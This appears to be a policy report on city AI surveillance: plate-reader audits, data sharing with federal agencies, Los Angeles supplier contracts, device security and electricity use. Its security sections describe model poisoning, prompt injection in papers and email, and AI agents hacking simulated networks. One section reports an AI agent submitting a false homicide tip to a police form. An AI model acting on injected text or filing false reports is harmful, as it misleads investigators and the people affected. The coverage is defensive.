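Random samples work well for finding common problems. If 2 percent of searches are improper, a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,000 is improper, auditors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Looking for patterns is a cheaper way to find rare misuse, and software can do this every night at almost no cost.

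People outside the police should also see the audit results. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Los Angeles County ALPR Privacy Policy* (2026) commits the department to an internal audit at least once a year and to reports every six months to the inspector general, a civilian commission and the county's elected board. The department keeps data as long as the city's police do, but outsiders are more likely to notice if its audits stop.

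### Officers who search for private reasons

In July 2026, five former police officers in Albany, Georgia, were arrested after an internal audit found repeated Flock searches that allegedly had nothing to do with police work. Biometric Update reports that they face 21 counts of misusing plate data and five of violating their oaths of office.

In an earlier case, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times, according to the state's police licensing commission. A rule that flags any plate one user searches more than, say, five times in a month would have caught him early. The alert would have had to go to someone outside his department, because he ran it.

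These people all had passwords and, at least on paper, a right to use the system, so encryption and firewalls would not have stopped them. The most useful deterrents are probably a log that officers know someone reads and a written rule that misuse leads to discipline. Los Angeles lacked a clear rule on discipline, and the inspector general recommended adding one.

### How local plate data reached federal agencies

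Since 2025, the main dispute over license plate data in the United States has been about immigration enforcement. Several states and many cities forbid their police to help with it, yet federal agents have repeatedly been able to search data from local cameras.

*Leaving the Door Wide Open*, an October 2025 report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, revealed that a Flock pilot programme had let federal agencies search licence plate data without the knowledge or consent of the police departments that collected it. The report also described departments that had shared their data directly with the Border Patrol, and local officers who had run searches for immigration agents.

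The Illinois secretary of state also uncovered the same pilot when he examined a sample of 12 police agencies. He found that US Customs and Border Protection could search cameras on the state's roads, and he judged this illegal. Flock denied breaking the law but conceded that it had not kept federal users' permissions distinct enough, and it paused its federal pilots nationwide.

Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety’s biggest government customers*, reports another problem with supplier settings in Oxnard, California. An audit there found that a "nationwide query" let outside agencies search the city's data, although the police had set the system to prevent it.

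In Dayton, Ohio, the city itself was at fault. When the city commission approved plate readers in 2022, the rules were supposed to require authorisation before anyone outside the police department received data. A police commander switched on automatic sharing without setting up the authorisation review. His successor noticed in October 2025 that far more agencies had access than expected, and the city turned off all outside sharing the following April.

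By then at least 140 outside agencies had made about 7,100 searches with immigration-related reasons through a system that could include Dayton's cameras. The Border Patrol made 3,703 of them, slightly more than half. A sheriff's office in Georgia made another 779, which a ban on federal users alone would not have stopped. One search can cover many cities at once, so the 7,100 searches did not necessarily all return results from Dayton. The city could not tell how many found a car there, or whether anyone was detained as a result. Its log recorded the searches but not which cameras had produced the results, and any city that shares data should require a record of both.

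The inspector general also cites an internal audit in Mountain View, California, where search terms such as "ICE" and "immigration" suggested that the city's own officers were searching on behalf of federal agencies. Turning off outside access does not prevent such searches. The reason logged for a search does not prove what the officer did with the result, so the next step is to interview the officer and read the case file.

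The safest setting is to share with nobody by default. This slows the police somewhat when they are looking for cars that cross city limits, as many do in a large urban area. A neighbouring force can still ask about a car in a specific case, or ask the city to add the plate to its hot list, and the city keeps a record of each request. Los Angeles shares with 15 California agencies under written agreements that forbid passing the data on. It has promised to end an agreement if it learns of a violation, but it is unlikely to learn of one because the agreements do not require partners to audit their use and Los Angeles does not regularly inspect their searches.

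### Three suppliers and a missing agreement in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police bought or borrowed license plate readers from three companies. Motorola Solutions supplied 160 on poles, 140 on the roofs of police cars and a few on trailers. Flock Safety supplied another 138 on poles. Axon's readers are part of the video system inside about 1,500 police cars.

Axon's evidence software cannot search by plate, so Axon arranged for officers to search its readings through Flock's application. Under the Axon contract, the police owned these readings, which came from the department's largest group of cameras. But no written agreement with either company covered how Flock had to protect the readings or what it could do with them. The inspector general concluded that the extent of Flock's access was unknown.

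Flock's agreements with the department contradicted each other. According to the inspector general, the 2023 agreement let Flock keep rights to any recordings or data provided through its service and use them for any purpose. A second agreement, from January 2025, covered 50 cameras that Flock lent the city after the Palisades fire. It made the police the "sole and exclusive owner" of the data but let Flock use anonymised data to improve its products. It also made the city responsible for the data and contained no provision for a breach caused by Flock. The space for the city attorney's signature was blank. The agreement was for six months, but the cameras were still on loan in July 2026.

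In 2020 the state auditor recommended that the department add data safeguards to its plate-reader contracts. It did not, perhaps partly because it acquired much of the equipment outside normal purchasing. A police charity paid for 49 cameras with donations from homeowners' associations, and another 50 were free. The inspector general therefore recommended that the Board of Police Commissioners approve every plate-reader agreement, even if no payment is involved. This is sensible, because the price of a camera doesn't affect how much data it collects.

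### The break with Flock and the negotiations

On 11 July 2026, the day after the inspector general's report, the department announced that it had stopped using Flock. According to the inspector general's dates, the three-year agreement had already ended in June. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, said in a statement, "The sticking point is around having very clear terms about who owns the data" (quoted in Smalley, *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety*). The department also complained that the terms on security, sharing and breach notification were unclear, according to CALÓ News.

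Flock called the decision a surprise and blamed "misconceptions". It said it had been working with the department on strong privacy protections, strict auditability and limits on access. Flock also says that its customers own their data and decide who can search them, that federal sharing is off by default, and that federal agencies are not part of its statewide or national search services.

These assurances may describe the product accurately today, but they don't answer the complaint. The 2023 agreement gave Flock rights that an owner would not normally give away, and the federal pilots bypassed controls that customers thought they had. A supplier can also change a default setting, whereas the city has grounds to sue if the supplier breaks a contract term.

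Days after the announcement, Los Angeles City Council District 13's *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA?* (2026) told residents that the police were negotiating a new contract with Flock. Rogelberg reports that the contract would give the department all data and metadata, and forbid Flock to share them with anyone else or train AI on them. In early October, *LA Council to Review New Police License Plate Camera Contracts* (2026) named only Axon and Motorola as current suppliers, which suggests that the talks with Flock had not yet produced an agreement.

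Axon has gained the most from the pause so far. In September the police commissioners approved a ten-year, $235 million contract with the company that includes plate readers for more than 1,600 patrol cars. Police officials called the contract the template for all plate-reader suppliers. It covers data ownership, limits on use and regular audits, according to *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026).

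The commissioners also approved a free three-month trial of Axon cameras on streetlights, 30 of them according to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Rainey (2026) reports in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* that the city council voted nine to six to block the trial, but needed ten votes. A subcontractor, Ubicquia, will install the cameras, and it advertises software that also identifies pedestrians. The city should check that the new template binds Ubicquia as firmly as it binds Axon, since the earlier gap was between a supplier and its partner.

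### The contract a city needs

Los Angeles had some good clauses, but they were scattered among its suppliers.

| Term | What the city should require | What Los Angeles had |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The city owns all readings, images and metadata, whoever owns the camera | Clear with Axon and for the loaned Flock cameras, but not in Flock's 2023 agreement |
| Secondary use | None without written consent, including AI training and "anonymised" data | Flock could use data for any purpose under one agreement and anonymised data under the other |
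| Sharing | Off unless the city names the recipient in writing | Motorola needed written permission to share, and could never share with ICE |
| Audit | Access to the supplier's own logs at any time | The police could audit Motorola's privacy and security programme once a year, with 30 days' notice |
| Breach | Prompt notice, and the supplier pays for harm it causes | Nothing in the agreement for the loaned Flock cameras |
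| Deletion | A fixed period that includes backups, with written proof | Axon's contract covered deletion but set no retention period |
| Exit | Export in a usable format, then deletion of every copy | Axon's contract covered moving the data, but officers needed Flock to search them by plate |

Suppliers will object most to the ban on secondary use, because real images help them improve their software. A city can offer a compromise, such as cropped pictures of number plates with the time and place removed. It should not accept "anonymised" journey data, because it can usually be traced back to individuals.

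The breach clause also has to fit the city's legal deadline for reporting. A European city has 72 hours to report a breach, so a supplier that takes a week to tell the city is too slow. A 24-hour limit for the supplier would leave the city time to find out what happened. Liability needs a realistic cap too, because a small supplier cannot pay for a large breach without insurance.

Cities often neglect the exit clause because nobody likes to plan for the end of a contract while signing it. When Los Angeles stopped using Flock, it lost access to Flock's stored readings, and it may also have lost its only means of searching the in-car readings by plate. Los Angeles City Council District 14 asked what would happen to the data already collected. A good contract would have settled this in advance by setting dates for exporting and deleting the data and giving the city a right to check. A city can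 test the export once a year, while the supplier still wants the contract renewed.

City lawyers can start from the European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which were revised in 2025 to match the AI Act. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They cover rights to the city's data, documentation, human oversight and the supplier's duty to cooperate with audits. They are attached to a contract and leave matters such as payment and general liability to its main text, so a city that used them alone would still lack several of the terms listed in the table. The lighter version is probably meant for plate readers, but these record so many people that the city should use the full version's stricter clauses on data and audits anyway.

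In the United States, San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could agree on what to ask of AI suppliers. The coalition's free templates include a vendor agreement and a fact sheet where the supplier describes the system, its training data and its tested performance. The fact sheet is most useful before a city chooses a supplier, because the city can still reject a company that doesn't describe its training data. Shared templates also help small cities, which have little power on their own to change a large company's standard terms.

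Cities need to check that these clauses are followed. A named official should keep the list of agencies with access and compare it every month with what the software actually allows, using a test account from outside the city to check that prohibited searches fail. Dayton had good rules for three years before anyone noticed that its system did not comply with them.

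## Securing cameras, signals and city networks

Rules on who may search license plate data restrict authorized users but don't stop outsiders who break into the system. A contract clause on breaches only determines who pays afterwards.

A city is unusually hard to defend because it has a lot of equipment, much of it on poles or in street cabinets where attackers can easily reach it. The example city has 1,000 cameras and 100 edge computers, so a contractor who set up 99 percent of them correctly would still leave 11 badly configured. If a technician needed half an hour at each device to install an urgent update, updating them all would take 550 hours, or about 14 working weeks.

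Traffic signal controllers can stay in service for decades, and many were designed for closed networks, so connecting them to new software gives intruders a way to reach them. CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023), written jointly by seven security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gives the example of an attacker who enters through a network of street sensors and moves on to the emergency alert system. The agencies also warn that when several suppliers each run part of the system, nobody may have a full view of the risks. The city employees responsible for that overview may be a small team that also handles routine IT support. A failure can be more serious than lost data because it can stop a pump or turn off the lights at a junction.

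### The attack surface of the example city

The table scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The scores are rough judgements, and each city should replace them with its own.

| Part of the system | What could happen | Likelihood | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and office network | Criminals use a stolen password to get in and encrypt the city's files | 4 | 4 | 16 |
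| Suppliers' platforms and remote access | A break-in at one supplier exposes all its customers | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 cameras | A setup error puts live video on the internet | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Traffic signals | An outsider changes the timing or puts junctions out of service | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 edge computers | A thief takes one and reads what it stores | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Web forms and chatbots | Software files false reports, or hidden text misdirects an assistant | 3 | 2 | 6 |
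| AI models | Someone fools a classifier or corrupts its training data | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The ordinary office network ranks first, although it has the least to do with AI. Multiplying the scores can rank a frequent nuisance above a rare disaster, so anything with a harm score of 5 needs a manual fallback, whatever its total.

### Cameras open to the internet

In December 2025 the public learned that two researchers, Benn Jordan and Jon Gaines, had found live video from Flock Safety's Condor cameras on the open internet. Condors can turn and zoom to follow people, unlike Flock's plate readers, which photograph cars. According to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, at least 60 Condors were streaming without a password, and anyone could download 30 days of recordings, change settings and read the logs. The reporter checked this by standing under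 a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone. Another camera showed children on a playground. News reports collected in the OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* name Douglas County and Cedar Rapids among the places affected.

Flock first described a limited misconfiguration of a few devices, which it had already corrected, according to PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025). Three months later, its head of security blamed a mobile carrier that had moved some cameras from a private network to the public one (Castaldo, 2026, *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*). This exposed a diagnostic page for technicians, which required no password because Flock expected only a technician standing near the camera to open it. Flock has since added a login and an alarm for such network changes.

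Castaldo denies that outsiders could control the cameras or alter recordings. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reports that they could "manipulate" the feeds. If that refers to the settings, the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Castaldo also writes that outsiders saw no more than a person standing under the camera would. If 404 Media is right about the archive, that comparison fails, because a passer-by cannot view the past month's footage of a playground.

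The carrier's mistake exposed the video because the cameras had no second layer of protection. Officials could not have seen the problem by inspecting the pole. A scan of the city's own network would have missed it too, because the network addresses probably belonged to the carrier. A city has to get the list of addresses from the supplier and test them from outside.

Castaldo also complains that Jordan published his video without first reporting the problem to Flock. Cities benefit from private reports of security flaws before they become public and can encourage them by publishing a contact address and promising not to sue researchers who use it in good faith.

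### Flaws in the devices and a camera taken off its pole

In November 2025 Gaines published a paper with 51 findings about Flock's plate readers, gunshot detectors and other devices, including hard-coded passwords. Flock Safety (2025) replied that exploiting the flaws required physical access and detailed knowledge of the hardware, and that customers did not need to do anything. Castaldo later wrote that Gaines's findings were real but all low-severity, and that the device Gaines tested had never received the normal updates.

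The public register of software flaws supports this only in part. SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation's Largest Private Surveillance Network*, a blog article sharply critical of Flock, checked 15 entries in September 2026. Seven early entries, for gunshot detectors and plate readers, score between 2.0 and 6.4 out of 10, which is low to medium. But four of the 15 score 7.5 or more and are listed as open to attack over a network. The scores rate each flaw in isolation and do not show whether anyone could reach a particular city's cameras.

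That same month, Flock's point about physical access became much less reassuring. A group calling itself stegan0gram took down a working Flock camera and copied its software, Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*. The camera had very likely stood in Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, according to Lee (2026) in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the camera held those clips, 1.6 million images and an encryption key. SimeonOnSecurity says the key was on the same storage as the files it was supposed to protect. Flock said that nobody had reported the flaws through its disclosure process and that it had too little detail to assess the claims.

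The camera ran a version of Android whose security patches dated from June 2018, although Flock had built the software in June 2025. The patch date may overstate the problem, because Flock says it writes its own fixes into the old system. A city can ask for the list of those fixes and have a tester check them.

Restricting physical access is a poor defence for a device on a public pole. A city should assume that some cameras will be stolen, and require the supplier to cancel a missing camera's credentials remotely within hours. Any short retention period also has to apply to data stored inside the camera. The proposal to match plates in the camera and delete everything else leaves less data for a thief to recover, but the hot list's encryption key has to be stored in a chip that resists copying.

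### Talking crossings and traffic lights

In April 2025, pedestrian crossings in Palo Alto, Menlo Park, Redwood City and Seattle began to speak in fake voices of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Technicians can set up the crossing buttons from a phone over a short-range wireless link, and pranksters apparently got in because the factory passcode still worked. The lights kept their normal timing.

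Palo Alto responded to the tampering, which many people found funny, by switching off the voice function at the affected crossings. This left blind pedestrians without the spoken messages intended for them. Recovery required restoring the recordings and changing the passcodes one button at a time.

Attackers can change traffic lights, but only within limits. With permission from a road agency in Michigan, Ghena and colleagues (2014) showed that they could take control of signals on its wireless network, which lacked encryption and used factory passwords. They could change the timing, but a separate controller prevents conflicting greens. If it detects a conflict, it switches the junction to flashing red until someone resets it on site. An attacker could still cause traffic jams, which can delay an ambulance. A city should never let a software project replace the separate controller.

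### Ransomware in St Paul

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The criminals often also steal copies and threaten to publish them. St Paul, Minnesota, noticed an intrusion on 25 July 2025 and shut down most of its network three days later to stop it spreading. Residents lost access to online payments and library services, and staff lost access to many internal systems, but emergency calls still worked. The governor sent the National Guard's cyber specialists.

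The city refused to pay, and a group called Interlock then published 43 gigabytes of files, mostly from a parks department shared drive. About 3,500 employees had to go to an auditorium to prove their identity and get new passwords, and restoring services took weeks. The attackers did not need a flaw in a camera to disrupt the city. The city did more damage to its services by disconnecting them than the attackers did, but it was probably right to disconnect them because it could not yet know how far the intruders had got.

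Attacks on physical controls are less common but continue. In August 2026 US agencies warned that hackers, probably Iranian, were still targeting internet-connected Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves at water utilities. This Week in Security (2026) reports that the attackers used AI to write their scripts, but adds that the devices were already highly vulnerable. Taking the controllers off the internet would stop this kind of attack, whether or not AI wrote the script.

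### Attacks on the AI itself

An attacker can also manipulate a model's inputs or training data without breaking into the network. To test the first method, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few stickers on a real stop sign, and their image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. This was a controlled experiment in which the researchers chose both the stickers and the classifier. People use cruder methods on actual streets. Some British drivers fit "ghost" number plates, which look normal to the eye but not to an infrared camera, so drivers can defeat a plate-recognition system without knowing anything about its model.

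The second method is to corrupt the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give language models a hidden fault triggered by a particular phrase. About the same number worked on models of very different sizes. This too was a laboratory result, and there is no well-documented case from a city camera system. In a city, the most likely route is the button operators use to mark alerts right or wrong. If the supplier retrains the model on those marks, one careless or hostile operator can train it to stop flagging something. Keeping the marks in a separate file until a second person has checked a sample removes most of this risk.

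Hidden text that misdirects AI assistants has already appeared outside the laboratory. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat text in a document as an instruction. In 2025 journalists found research papers containing invisible instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. That year security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant disclose internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known abuse.

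An attacker could use the same trick on a city assistant that summarises complaints, through a resident's attachment. Filters catch some of these attacks, but it is safer to prevent any assistant that reads outsiders' text from opening confidential files or sending messages without a person's approval. This makes the assistant less useful, but it is a reasonable trade-off for a complaints desk.

### What AI agents change

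An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

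GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real city's network.

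The simulated company's lack of defenders, however, matters less for cities than it might seem. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that when US government test teams got deep into the networks of two infrastructure operators, only one operator detected and contained the initial break-in. A town with no IT staff on duty at night is in much the same position as the simulated company during those hours.

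Industrial controls are not safe either. In spring 2026, no model had completed the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos later completed both that simulation and the office network simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

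Safeguards will also matter less over time, because anyone can run a freely downloadable model without them. These models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, they could match the December results by about mid-2027, well within the life of a camera bought today.

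Real-world attacks have so far been more ordinary. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Small cities used to have some protection because they were not interesting enough for a skilled attacker to spend a week on, but they are losing it because attacks now take less effort.

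Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in connected devices, as Geller reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026), and manufacturers can then repair them. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. This seems right for cities, because an attacker loses little when an agent fails repeatedly, while a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects the signal network causes the outage it was meant to prevent.

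### An agent that meant no harm

Some agents cause trouble without an attacker. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, 2026).

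The tip was marked as spam, so the direct harm was small. But Anthropic didn't tell the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the form, and a detective could have spent some of that time on a false lead.

It is better for a city to leave its tip forms open to people without accounts, limit how many entries one source can send, and have a person look for independent support before anyone acts on a tip. Requiring an account for every form would deter frightened witnesses, who are the people a tip line exists for. The same human check is needed when an AI tool sorts the reports, because the tool could otherwise treat something another AI system made up as evidence.

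### The defences, in order

The five countries' 2023 guidance is still a good basis because most attacks exploit familiar weaknesses. Its main shortcoming is that it doesn't call for fast enough action. After the December tests, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install urgent updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

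Securing a city's network starts with an inventory, because staff can't protect devices they have forgotten. For each device, the city records the location, owner, software version, network address, who has access and the date the manufacturer will stop issuing updates. CISA also recommends listing the outside services that the city and its suppliers depend on. Staff can check the inventory by picking 20 poles at random and comparing the devices on them with the inventory's entries. The city then identifies the few systems it cannot do without, such as water pumps and emergency calls, and protects those first.

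Next, the city puts cameras, signals, water controls and office computers on separate networks, with only the connections each one needs. A camera needs to reach the video platform, for example, but not the payroll system. The guidance recommends "zero trust", which means checking every new connection, even from inside the network. Old controllers often cannot do these checks, so the city isolates them and guards the single link to them. As a result, engineers can no longer adjust a signal from any laptop.

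Secure defaults come third, and would have prevented both the crossing prank and the Condor exposure. The installer gives every device its own password, switches off unused functions, and hands over the system only after a second person has tried to get in with the factory settings. Staff need a second proof of identity as well as a password. Under the guidance, administrators should check what happens when that second step fails, because some systems then let everyone in.

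Devices should verify that updates are genuine and then install them automatically, given the 14 weeks of manual work. Signals are an exception because a faulty update could put every junction out of service at once. Technicians should first try each update on a spare controller and then at one quiet junction. Equipment that no longer receives updates needs a replacement date. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. An unsupported camera that still takes good pictures is a typical example.

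A city should ask a supplier for more than certificates, which mainly concern the company's procedures and do not prove that a given camera is secure. Flock listed five international security and privacy certifications in March 2026, six months before the contents of the stolen camera appeared. Castaldo offers to help customers with their own independent tests, and cities should accept. They should also ask how quickly the supplier fixed its last serious flaw and whether its staff can reach the city's network without the city's approval.

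Under the guidance, operators should also plan to disconnect systems and run them by hand. Traffic signals can fall back on fixed timings stored in the cabinet, and a benefits office can use paper forms. These plans only work if people have tried them, so a city could disconnect its traffic platform for an hour one Sunday morning to find out what fails.

The last task is recovery. Ransomware looks for backups and destroys them, so at least one copy has to stay disconnected from the network. The response plan needs a paper copy, and the guidance recommends an exercise every year. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, shows that infrastructure operators were giving themselves similar advice in November 2026. A useful exercise restores a real system from the backup and measures how many hours that takes. St Paul's experience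 suggests that the exercise should also cover how thousands of employees will prove who they are when nobody can trust the login system.

These measures help only if someone notices the intrusion. Signs include a device on the network that isn't in the inventory, a camera sending far more data than usual, a supplier login at 3 a.m., and a signal setting changed without a work order. Few small cities can pay people to watch for these around the clock, but several could share a monitoring service.

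### What EU law requires

The NIS2 directive, which EU countries had to apply from October 2024, sets security duties for operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. It generally covers organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover. A municipal water company is therefore probably covered, but the city administration is covered only if its country extended the rules to local government. Traffic control is a borderline case, because the directive exempts public bodies for which traffic control is not an essential part of their work.

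Operators covered by NIS2 must manage risks from their suppliers, keep backups and train managers, who can be held liable for failures. They must warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within a month of that notification. If attackers took personal data, operators must also notify the data protection regulator separately, so the response plan should name who writes each report.

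Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given makers of connected products 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years, which matches the example city's replacement cycle. These design rules do not cover cameras sold before that date unless the maker substantially changes the cameras, so a city that buys in 2027 should ask for the same terms in the tender, or wait. Also from December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be protected against corrupted training data and misleading inputs.

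### Less federal help for US cities

American cities have no general equivalent of these laws and have relied more on federal help, which has shrunk. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that led the 2023 guidance, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings to states and cities and monitors their networks, lost its federal funding on 30 September 2025 and moved to paid membership. A $1 billion grant programme for state and local cybersecurity lapsed the same day, but Congress then revived it through temporary extensions.

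A grant that may lapse suits a one-time expense, such as separating the networks, but not the salary of the person who watches the alarms. Cities should also arrange emergency help from their state and neighbours before they need it. St Paul could call on the National Guard, but a wave of cheap automated attacks might hit several cities in one state in the same week, and the Guard's specialists could not be in all of them.

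## Estimating how much electricity a city AI system uses

A city can start estimating electricity use from the device inventory it also needs for security. For each type of device, the city multiplies the number of devices by their average power and by the hours they run. A device that draws 10 watts for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 87.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a thousand of them use 87.6 megawatt-hours (MWh).

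Servers need one more step, because the room they stand in also uses electricity for cooling and power equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity of a data centre or server room divided by the electricity its computers use. With power in watts, the formula is:

MWh a year = (street devices + network equipment + servers × PUE) × hours ÷ 1,000,000

### Average power and rated power

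A device's label usually gives its rated power, which is the most it is designed to draw. Most devices draw much less most of the time. *FM-CAC* (Yang, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) tested object detection on a small edge computer with a maximum of 15 W. The computer drew between 4.1 and 10.0 W, depending on the model and settings, so a city that used 15 W in its estimate would overestimate the power draw by at least 50 percent. For servers running language models, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) assumes 70 percent of rated power and also tests 40 and 90 percent.

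It is better to measure electricity use directly. A technician can put a meter on one camera and one street cabinet for a week, including the nights, when some cameras switch on infrared lamps. On servers, software can log the power used by the processors and memory while an AI task runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WattsOnAI*, found that their logging tool slowed a task by about 5 percent when it took ten readings a second, but by less than 1 percent when it took one every five seconds. A meter at the server's socket also captures the electricity used by fans and lost in the power supply.

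### The example city

| Part | Number and average power | MWh a year | Extra MWh if power is 50% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 1,000 at 10 W | 87.6 | 43.8 |
| Edge computers | 100 at 40 W | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| Servers | 5 kW, PUE of 1.4 | 61.3 | 30.7 |
| Total | | 184 | |

The assumption about the cameras matters most because they account for nearly half of the total. It is also one of the easiest to check with a meter. If the cameras were there before the AI, the city should report 96 MWh as the electricity use added by the AI and 184 MWh as the use of the whole system.

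The PUE of 1.4 is probably optimistic for a small server room. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses 1.45 as the average for US data centres, and *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) uses an industry average of 1.56. At 1.56, the servers would need 68 MWh. In a badly cooled room with a PUE of 2, they would need as much electricity as all the cameras. The total also leaves out the network. If each edge computer's cabinet has a switch that draws 10 W, the switches would add 8.8 MWh.

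At €0.20 per kWh, 184 MWh costs about €37,000 a year. About 43 French households use that much, based on the average in *Understanding Efficiency* (2026). Street lighting uses far more. If the city has one LED streetlight for every ten residents, and each draws 50 W for 4,100 hours a year, the lights use 10,250 MWh. The AI system adds 1.8 percent to that, so dimming the lights slightly would save as much as switching off every camera and server. But a camera runs day and night, so adding one to a pole with an LED lamp raises that pole's electricity use by 43 percent, which matters if the pole runs on a battery or a solar panel.

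### What the Bengaluru tests measured

Bengaluru, India, has more than 5,000 safety cameras. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge—Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (Sharma, Naman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers there tested a way to count traffic with them. The researchers used 42 minicomputers to replay recorded footage as 100 live camera streams. Edge computers detected each vehicle, followed it from frame to frame and sent only short summaries to a central computer, which forecast traffic a few minutes ahead.

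The smaller of the two edge computers processed about 200 frames a second and the larger about 400, enough for 8 and 16 cameras respectively at 25 frames a second per camera. With 32 streams, the two computers together drew 231.6 to 249.6 W, depending on how the software distributed the streams. That is 7.2 to 7.8 W per stream, excluding the camera's own power use.

*TrafficFab* (Arya, Naman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports a much lower figure of 2.3 W per stream, from analysing 50 streams with 116.2 W. The team also fitted 20 streams on the smaller computer. They accepted 20 analysed frames a second instead of 25, but that explains only part of the difference. A city should therefore ask for a measurement of the exact software and hardware it will buy.

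The example city assumes 40 W for ten cameras, or 4 W per stream, which lies between the two results. At the measured values, its edge computers would use between 20 and 68 MWh a year. Reading license plates could use more than that, because the Bengaluru tests used low-resolution video, which is good enough for counting cars but often too coarse for reading plates.

How the software assigns streams to computers affects power use as much as the choice of device. Arya and colleagues calculated that the same 50 streams would take 208.6 to 235.5 W under two simple rules, because these chose computers by capacity and ignored their power draw. When large workstations were also available, one of the rules started those first, which raised the total to 748.9 W. In a city where each edge computer is wired to its own ten cameras, software can't move streams to more efficient computers later, so planners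 have to compare the computers' measured power before buying them.

### Constant and triggered analysis

Continuous video analysis processes every frame, including hours of empty street. Triggered analysis starts only when something happens, such as a vehicle crossing a line. Many systems combine the two by running a small model all the time and a large one only when the small model's confidence is low.

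The Bengaluru figures show how much electricity this can save. A fully loaded edge computer used about 0.11 joules to find the vehicles in one frame. SAM3, a large general-purpose image model, used about 45 joules per frame (0.8 frames a second at about 36 W), roughly 400 times as much. The researchers used it only to label uncertain images for training. If the example city ran SAM3 on one frame a second from all 1,000 cameras, it would use 394 MWh a year, more than twice its present total. If the small model passed on only one in a hundred of those frames, SAM3 would use about 4 MWh a year.

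Triggering has two drawbacks. The large model never processes an event that the small one misses, so the city has to include the trigger when it tests for missed events. A computer also draws power while it waits for an event, so triggering saves a lot of electricity only if it lets the city buy fewer computers or put some to sleep.

### At the edge or in a data centre

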